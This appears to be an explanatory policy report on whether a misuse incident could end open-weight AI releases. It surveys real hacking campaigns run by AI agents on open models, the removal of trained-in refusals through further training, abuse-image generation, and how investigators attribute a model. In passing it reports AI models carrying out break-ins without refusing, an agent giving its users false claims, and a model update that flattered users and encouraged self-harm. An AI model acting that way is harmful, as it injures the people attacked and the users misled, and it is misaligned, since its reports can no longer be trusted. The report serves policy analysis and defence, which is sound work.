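# Could a misuse incident end the open release of frontier AI models?

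## What are open-weight releases, and what would stopping them mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, modify and run with enough hardware. The largest models have trillions of weights. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), begins its timeline of key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Since then, developers in China, the United States and France have released open-weight models at or near the highest capability of the time. Criminals can download these models too, and a bad enough cyberattack, biological incident or fraud carried out with one might persuade developers or governments to end open releases.

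A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or a partner controls. The user sends a request through a website or a programming interface (API) and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed.

"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source". Lambert reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

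Stopping these releases would deprive users of several benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists four. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and researchers can study a model's internals. Security teams can run a model on their own systems during an attack, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model to their needs when no company would do it for them.

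### Why a release cannot be recalled

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted the official copy, all the other copies would still work.

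Once a model's weights are released, users can avoid or remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, run on the developer's servers and are not included in the download. Others are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. Only one skilled person needs to make such a modified copy (a derivative), because others can then share it as freely as the original.

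A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt on gpt-oss failed. It is unclear whether this can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the model's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

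Nobody can monitor how an open-weight model is used on private machines, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. Tse and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source, which matters a good deal for any later investigation.

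Size limits all this somewhat. Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters, too many for any home computer to run. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the very largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. People without the hardware can rent access from cloud companies that host open models, but those companies can then monitor them.

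### Who releases frontier weights, and how far they trail

Four Chinese developers matter most. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash 1017, an update to one of its lighter models, in October, and in December it set conditions for releasing the weights of its future models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). TechNode reported that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in the same week. At 35 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the leading models.

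The newest entrant in the United States is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Amazon ranks it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks in its announcement, and compares it with models including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The main European company releasing open weights is France's Mistral. It published the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

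All of these open-weight models trail the best closed models, and the gap is usually measured by how much earlier a closed model reached the same level. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

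The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack unaided on simulated company networks. On one network, where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the networks had no active defenders. It also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

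The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model that month and got results close to AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills and, overall, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced only two months earlier, at 57 per cent on a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

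More recent figures measure general ability, not hacking. For each major open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. It was still the best open model on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's method excludes models that laboratories have not released, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier.

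The lag also depends on the type of task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly above Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest closed models, on one public test of software engineering (77.9 against 75.2). On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scores 20.5 against Fable 5.2's 72.6. AISI's two kinds of test show the same pattern. A crime that needs long, unsupervised work from the model is therefore further beyond the abilities of open-weight models than the headline figures suggest, at least for now.

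A dangerous ability normally appears first in a closed model, where its developer can monitor use, and some months later in an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Defenders can use the months in between to prepare.

### The forms closure can take

Closure is a decision by developers or governments to end the public release of frontier weights, wholly or in part. It can range from a delay of a few weeks to a halt by every country that has a frontier developer.

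The mildest form of stopping is delay, where the developer offers a new model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A twelve-day gap is ordinary scheduling, but a three-month wait would have more than doubled the lag at which the model reached the public.

Under a staged release, vetted users get access first and the public gets the weights later, if test results are acceptable. Casper and colleagues favour research on such schemes because developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

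A developer can also hold back only its strongest models. DeepSeek has adopted a rule of this kind, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each new model with the best downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, standard procedures apply. If it equals or beats that model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its server-side filters and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a safety margin below its red lines. The public could still use such a model through DeepSeek's website.

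This standard shifts as other developers release models. If Moonshot published something stronger, DeepSeek's next model could fall into a less strict category without any change in the model itself. This makes some sense because the rule is aimed at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. But if several developers had the same rule, one bold competitor could lead them all to release more capable models. Outsiders will also find the rule hard to check because, as ChinaTechNews points out, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses.

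A single developer might stop releasing open weights altogether, but the effect on the world's supply of open models would be modest while others continued. Had Moonshot never released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December would still have been at least as good as Ergo. By Raschka's index, losing the leading release would therefore have set open models back by at most three months.

Hosting platforms could remove models, which would make them harder to find but would not destroy them. A similar removal involved CyberStrikeAI, which is an open-source hacking tool rather than a model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page reports that in late 2026 its maker, ThreatBook, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub after attackers had used it to automate break-ins. Independent copies stayed online.

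A national ban could forbid developers from publishing weights or people in the country from using certain models. The measures governments have taken so far are narrower. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a US order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese draft that would require approval before frontier models go abroad but would approve open-source technology automatically. Some in Washington have proposed barring Chinese models outright. A ban on use would leave the weights available elsewhere, and a ban on publishing would bind only developers within that government's reach.

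The most severe form is a coordinated halt, where all the main releasers stop by agreement among themselves or among their governments. Because of where those companies are based, it would have to include at least China, the United States and France. Under any less severe form, the best downloadable model would keep improving.

Even a coordinated halt would affect only future models. If every developer had stopped on 3 December 2026, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have had a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, the leading closed model three months earlier. People who have the weights could also keep improving them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was itself made by giving Kimi K3 much more training, although few people outside the large companies could pay for training on that scale. A halt would still help, because closed models would move further ahead and defenders would use them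 to repair the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with the old open models.

After a misuse incident, the model involved would already be on an unknown number of private machines, and stopping open releases would not remove those copies. The decision to stop would have to be justified by the harm the next model might do.

### From an incident to a decision

A trigger incident is a harmful event that leads to closure that would not otherwise have happened at that time. Four things have to happen for an event to qualify.

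A serious harm must occur, and investigators must then identify the AI model involved. Police may arrest a hacker (actor attribution) without learning which model the hacker used (model attribution).

Counterfactual attribution is also necessary, which means establishing that the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the open weights. Both sides can use the capability gap in their arguments. If closed models could do the same thing months earlier, defenders of open release can say that the culprit would have used one of those instead. Their opponents can reply that a closed provider might have noticed and cut off the culprit's access.

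Finally, someone with the power to stop releases must use it, and that power is divided among companies and governments. Moonshot can stop its own releases, and the Chinese government can stop those of four of the leading developers, but neither can stop Amazon's or Mistral's.

A frightened government might act on the mere suspicion that an open model was involved, even with the middle two links missing. A developer might also stop publishing weights because it earns more by selling access, in which case no incident would have caused the closure.

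## What harm has been traced to open-weight models so far?

Since July 2025, security researchers have reported that attackers used open-weight models in at least five hacking campaigns against real targets. The most serious confirmed breaches date from August 2026 onwards, and in one of them the attackers accessed more than a million personal records. Open-weight image models have a longer record of harm. Criminals use modified copies of them to make sexual abuse images of children. Nobody appears to have traced a biological attack to an open-weight model.

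In two of the five hacking campaigns, and probably in a third, the attackers used the model through another company's service, without needing to download the weights. That company could have cut them off, as a closed provider can, so these campaigns are weaker evidence against open release than they first appear.

### Malware that queries a model

In July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) discovered LameHug, malware that used a language model to write its instructions during the attack instead of carrying them, as malware normally does. On 10 July, CERT-UA received reports of emails sent to government bodies from hijacked accounts by attackers posing as ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). The attached malware explored the victim's computer and stole data. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it as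 the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba with downloadable weights. In the alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

The LameHug malware got its instructions from a Qwen model running on Hugging Face's own service, so Hugging Face could have stopped those instructions by blocking the malware's requests.

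In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so no model provider could have seen or refused its requests. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET had not seen it in a real attack.

Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. It had no victims, and a government that restricted open weights during those two days would have been reacting to a university experiment.

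### Break-ins run by AI agents

By 2026 hackers were using models as agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Amazon described an early case of large-scale AI-assisted hacking in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026). Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. The attackers used some of the firewalls to get further into the networks. They stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and targeted backup systems, a common step before a ransomware attack.

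The attackers had limited skills. They relied on weak passwords, failed at almost anything more difficult and moved on when they met good defences. Amazon concluded that AI had let them work on a scale that would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. Amazon shared its technical evidence with partners to help them disrupt the campaign.

Amazon's account does not show that an open-weight model was involved. It says that the attackers used at least two commercial AI providers but does not name them. The Machine Herald's *AI-Augmented Threat Actor Breached 600 FortiGate Firewalls in Five Weeks* (2026) names DeepSeek and Claude, but the article lists an AI model as its contributor, so it is weak evidence. Even if the article is right, DeepSeek sells access to its models, so the attackers could have paid for that access rather than downloaded the weights.

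Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to identify the models used in a smaller campaign. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai had connected DeepSeek to a program that let it choose targets and attack them. In a May 2026 session, DeepSeek looked for organisations with a known software flaw, failed to get in, researched other flaws and tried again with a better one. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes, but it did not break into anything.

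The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still thinks DeepSeek came close to succeeding, because only the targets' settings stopped it and less carefully configured systems would have been vulnerable.

The same hacker had tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. DeepSeek was more permissive, which Unit 42 considers the likely reason the hacker chose it. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have closed the account too. The case therefore compares a strict provider with a lax one, rather than closed models with open ones.

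#### Attacks with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Three months later, agents running on open-weight models were breaking into the systems of real organisations. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign in August and September that used Cairn, an open-source program for security testing. Cairn gives a model a target and a goal, then lets it work until it succeeds, runs out of options or is told to stop. According to Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10 of them.

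Thirteen of the operations ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and twelve on two versions of DeepSeek V4. None of the models refused. The targets included seven companies in the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, three organisations in defence or defence policy and four human rights or civil society groups. At an American teachers' union, the agents reached more than one million member records. At a semiconductor company they created new administrator accounts, and at a standards body they overwrote a document for a live ballot.

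Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attacks were meant to gather intelligence for China, and believes that a single operator or small team carried them all out. The attackers often typed little more than the target's web address and a one-line goal, though one task included access details that somebody had collected beforehand. Unit 42 found that the agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more sophisticated, so ordinary precautions such as installing updates would still have helped.

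A newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, turned up in attacks on South Korean banks. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October. The attackers targeted at least nine banks. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

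The attacker used ARTEX, another Chinese security-testing program. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the attacks to servers that held records of the attacker's work. According to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 for additional work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

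This campaign is hard to blame on open weights because the attacker also used a closed model and, CrowdStrike thinks, probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to AI models. The records suggest that the attacker had no definite plan to make money.

South Korean police opened an investigation, and ARTEX's developer withdrew the program. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported on 9 October that there would be no more public versions. The closure applied to the software that directed the models, while DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights stayed available.

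Eight days later another ARTEX campaign began. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Over eleven days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, mainly foreign ministries and other government bodies, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of them. It thinks Vapor Panda used ARTEX to gain more footholds in less time, and that the group's underlying mission did not change.

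#### Attacks where the model is unknown

Many reports name the hacking program but not the model it ran on. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes break-ins at two East Asian universities. Cairn's agents got in by finding and exploiting a flaw in a medical imaging program that was unknown to the program's makers, whereas Unit 42's case involved familiar weaknesses. If an open-weight model found the flaw, this would be the most technically impressive attack yet traced to such a model, but Greig does not identify the model.

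Greig also lists attacks with Cairn on online retailers and American aerospace companies, and one with ARTEX on the software company ConnectWise. None of these attacks can count as open-weight harm without more evidence. The FBI has warned that ARTEX can turn any large language model, including closed ones, into a hacking tool. A headline about hackers using "open-source AI" may refer only to the program that directs the model.

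### Do criminals prefer open models?

DeepSeek's models appear in four of the five campaigns where researchers named an open-weight model, which suggests that attackers favor them. Unit 42's explanation, that hackers pick whichever model puts up the least resistance, is plausible. But all four campaigns involved Chinese-speaking operators or a Chinese group, for whom DeepSeek is an obvious choice anyway, so the pattern may not hold for criminals elsewhere.

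Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. Criminals used to buy special-purpose malicious models or stolen access to commercial ones, and can now make their own by modifying GLM-5.2. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in the same article, before the break-ins of August to October, that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was poor and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

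The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators learned what had happened in the FortiGate campaign, the May campaign, the Korean bank attacks and the university break-ins because the attackers left their own servers open to the internet. In the May campaign, DeepSeek itself exposed the hacker's files by mistake. More careful attackers are less likely to be in the record, and they have good reason to run an open-weight model privately.

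In 2025, Anthropic discovered that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) also points out that Anthropic caught them only because they were using its own platform, where its staff look for abuse. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine this way. Published cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones, by an unknown amount.

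Criminals can also use open models that other people run on their own servers and leave reachable from the internet without proper protection. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of such servers in January 2026. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the survey found hackers exploiting thousands of open models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing, disinformation and child abuse material.

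That summary is AI-generated and describes no particular crime or victim, so it is better evidence of opportunity than of damage. An unprotected server lets a criminal use a model without paying for hardware or being monitored by a provider, and many of these models may also have had their safeguards removed. It is much less clear how often criminals have taken advantage of this and what losses they have caused.

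### Abuse images and fraud

The link between open weights and harm is strongest for sexual abuse images of children. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the best-known family of open image models.

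Openness matters more here than in most of the hacking cases, because an offender who runs a modified copy at home avoids the filters and reporting of a closed image service. Image models are often small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

The claim by Bengio and colleagues, which is about tools in general, establishes that a whole category of crime now relies mainly on derivatives of open-weight models. Nobody has shown this for hacking or fraud. Investigators may not have identified the model behind each image, and some images may have come from closed models.

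"Nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, are harder to classify. Their makers can use an open or a closed model, and the victim sees only the resulting picture. Unless investigators examine the tool itself, they can only assume that it uses an open-weight model. That assumption is often reasonable, since closed services can forbid this use, but these cases should not be counted with those where the model is known.

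Scams with cloned voices and faces pose the same problem. A criminal who fakes a call from a relative or a manager must have had access to cloning software, but that software exists in both open and closed versions. Developers can put hidden marks in AI-generated material to show where it came from, but Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove or forge them. The size of the loss in a cloning scam therefore doesn't measure the harm done by open weights.

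There is similarly little evidence linking written fraud to open-weight models. The OECD entry mentions scams and phishing with open models, and a ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals could use GLM-5.2 to write fraudulent messages, but neither identifies a victim or gives a sum of money. Open-weight models have very likely helped with much ordinary fraud, because even a small model can easily write a convincing message. For the same reason, the criminals could have used almost any other model.

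### Biology

Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any biological attack, accident or illness to an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (July 2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet seen any widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against taking this as evidence of safety, since the models were improving quickly and people might recognise a dangerous one only after somebody had misused it.

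Their warning matters more now because open-weight models have passed the general ability of the new closed models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on in 2025. The companies added those safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. It is less certain whether open-weight models can give the same help with biology, because some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. There is no known case, but open models have been this capable for only a short time.

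A biological attack also requires materials, laboratory skill and someone who wants to carry it out. These requirements may be the main reason no such attack has been traced to an open model, and they would remain if open models improved further. But a biological attack could do so much more harm than a data breach that the absence of past cases is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

### Why none of this has ended open releases

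Developers kept publishing strong models throughout autumn 2026. Mistral Large 4 came out three weeks after ARTEX's developer withdrew the program, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed within a week. Amazon released Ergo less than three weeks after Unit 42 published its findings on GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's new conditions restrict its future releases but do not end them.

Open releases may have continued partly because the harm is spread out. Abuse images have accumulated over several years on many private computers, and no single event stands out as the moment when a government had to act. The same is true of phishing messages. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the hacking campaigns of 2026 had specific dates, named models and, in South Korea, well-known victims, and they did not end open releases either.

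The limited damage is probably a better explanation than a lack of political influence among the victims. The hackers exposed personal data and in some cases caused outages at banks, but there are no reports of deaths or of a bank failing as a result. Their victims included major banks, a large American union and government bodies in several countries, all of which have political influence. As for abuse images, few causes have broader political support than protecting children.

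A larger reason is that narrower remedies were available. In South Korea, ARTEX was the obvious thing to withdraw, and its developer withdrew it within days of the first reports. ThreatBook also took down CyberStrikeAI after attackers used it. Organisations could repair the weaknesses that let the agents in, and police could look for the person responsible. Governments can respond to sexual images by punishing the people who make them or by targeting the apps, as the European Union did with a ban on nudification apps that began to apply in December 2026. All of these steps are easier than stopping several companies in at least three countries from publishing weights.

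Narrow remedies can have this effect even when they work poorly. Vapor Panda was using ARTEX eight days after the program was withdrawn, and copies of an image model are as hard to recall as copies of a hacking tool. Licences are also weak, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. If officials came to see such measures as useless, they would have more reason to consider restricting the weights themselves.

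The latest open releases came only a few months after the first confirmed break-ins by agents running on open-weight models, and governments often take longer than that to write a law. The abuse images are better evidence that a serious harm can continue without ending open releases, because governments and developers have had years to respond to them.

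## Could investigators tell which model was used?

Investigators can usually name the model if the attacker used a closed one and its provider noticed the misuse. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, no company has a record of its use, and investigators mostly have to rely on the attacker making a mistake. There are techniques for identifying a model from the text it produces, but none is reliable enough to settle a disputed case.

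### Knowing the attacker but not the model

Identifying the culprit rarely depends on knowing whether AI was used. Police can trace a payment or an internet address to a thief whether the thief wrote the fraudulent email alone, with Claude or with a copy of Llama. Identifying the model requires evidence about software that may never have run on the victim's systems, and the victim may have only the email that the model wrote.

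In May 2026, Google found a program for exploiting an unknown software flaw before a criminal group could use the program on a large scale. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google knew which group it was and knew its record of mass attacks. Google was also sure that AI had helped write the program. It could not identify the model, but was confident that it was neither Gemini, Google's own model, nor Anthropic's Mythos.

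In the attacks on South Korean banks, by contrast, CrowdStrike could list the models the attacker had used but still described the attacker as unknown.

A government that wants to restrict open weights because of an attack needs to know which model the hacker used. This is often harder to establish than the hacker's guilt, which a court can decide without identifying the model.

### The provider's own records

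The provider of a closed model can see what each request asked for, when it was sent and which account sent it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigations that start from suspicious activity on Claude, so the investigators already know which model was used. They then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much a provider can learn this way. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms break-ins at a handful of the roughly 30 targets.

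Anthropic also estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that people's role was mostly to approve the important steps. Claude received thousands of requests, at times several per second, much faster than a person could type them. Anthropic could also see Claude's false claims to its users, which included login details that did not work and public information presented as a discovery. An investigator with only the victims' computers to examine could have learned very little of this.

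Anthropic has high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its full report does not set out the evidence, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Its claim that the attackers used its own model is easier to believe, because a company has less reason to falsely report that its product was used in a crime.

A provider's records can show which model an attacker used but lead investigators to the wrong person, because the account holder may be another victim. Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that some hackers appeared to be using AI accounts that belonged to companies they had compromised.

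The other gap is that each provider can see only how its own models are used, a limit Anthropic acknowledges for Claude. If the espionage group had also been running an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic's records would not have shown it.

Within that limit, providers can count misuse on a large scale. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud and biological misuse. No developer of an open-weight model could produce a comparable count for copies running on other people's machines.

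### Companies that host open models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep the same kind of records as a closed provider. Hugging Face, for example, could have logged LameHug's requests.

Even so, investigators may need to collect the evidence from several companies. If a hacker buys access through a reseller, the reseller may know who the customer is, the host may know which model was used, and the developer may know neither. The US standards agency NIST (2026) found in a review of AI monitoring that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer learns how people use its model only if the company running it monitors that use and passes the information on. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent this. The companies may also be in different countries, which would slow official requests.

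Sometimes the person hosting a model does not know that someone else is using it. Zenity Labs, a security research group, recorded a case in March 2026 in which someone connected to another person's exposed AI server and gave the model access to more than 150 hacking tools. The server ran Ollama, a common program for running open models. An owner who leaves a server exposed may not keep useful records, and investigators who traced an attack to the server could easily suspect the owner first.

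### Names and prompts inside malware

Malware that queries a model during an attack must contain instructions for reaching it, so researchers identified the models behind LameHug and PromptLock by examining the programs. Those instructions are good evidence of which model the malware's author meant to use. But they do not show that the model ever responded or that its responses did any damage, and in PromptLock's case there were no victims.

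Most AI-assisted malware probably contains nothing that identifies the model, because the model was used before the attack began and the finished program runs without it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3 per cent of the 832 accounts Anthropic studied had used AI to write malware.

### The attacker's own machine

The most detailed evidence comes from computers the attackers used. Programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save session records on the machine where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected many of these records after hackers accidentally exposed them online.

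OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) gives the fullest published example. A hacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner found the intrusion, copied the hacker's working folder before cleaning the machine, and gave the copy to OALABS. The folder held more than 1,000 AI sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

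The logs recorded the hacker's requests, the models' reasoning and the exact model versions he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. They also showed that Claude flagged only nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex flagged only one.

The hacker also gave away his identity. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

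In the espionage case, Anthropic knew immediately which model was used but had to work out who was behind the accounts. OALABS Research had no access to any provider's records, but it identified both the model and the hacker from one folder because the hacker was careless. Anthropic's records might have been misleading in the OALABS case. The hacker had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer in February, along with months of the developer's ordinary work, and OALABS found that both of them were using it. An investigator who started from the account would probably have reached the developer first.

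This kind of evidence can identify open-weight models just as well. If the hacker's tools had been connected to GLM-5.2 instead of Claude, the folder could have held much the same logs. Several of the known open-weight cases from 2026 were discovered because attackers had left their servers exposed.

Finding a model on a hacker's computer does not prove that the hacker used it in the crime. Cisco Talos examined a server whose Turkish-speaking operator secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The operator used AI throughout the server for maintenance and programming, but none of the recovered conversations linked the AI to the tools that did the damage. Talos also examined the case of a French-speaking hacker who had collected data from 54 systems. The researchers had the hacker's written instructions to the AI and the resulting tools, but no conversations.

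Police can seize a suspect's computer to look for evidence of which model was used, but they normally have to identify the suspect first. By then the suspect may have deleted the logs. If the model is still on the machine, investigators can examine it directly, which is much easier than identifying it from its output.

### Confessions

A suspect who confesses can say which model did which part of the work, which investigators may not be able to work out from the damage. But the suspect may know only the name of the program they used, or what a reseller claimed to be selling. A suspect facing prison may also have reasons to exaggerate how much the model decided. A confession is much stronger evidence if it matches files on the suspect's computer or the records of a company that hosted the model.

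Confessions also require an arrest, or at least a culprit who wants to talk, so they are unlikely in state espionage, which accounts for several of the known cases. Nobody appears to have confessed in any of the hacking campaigns involving open-weight models.

### The style of code and text

If there are no logs, investigators can still examine whatever the model produced, as Google did with a program in May 2026. CyberScoop lists the signs that a model had written it. The program had far more explanatory notes than a human programmer would normally write, and it contained an official severity score that did not exist.

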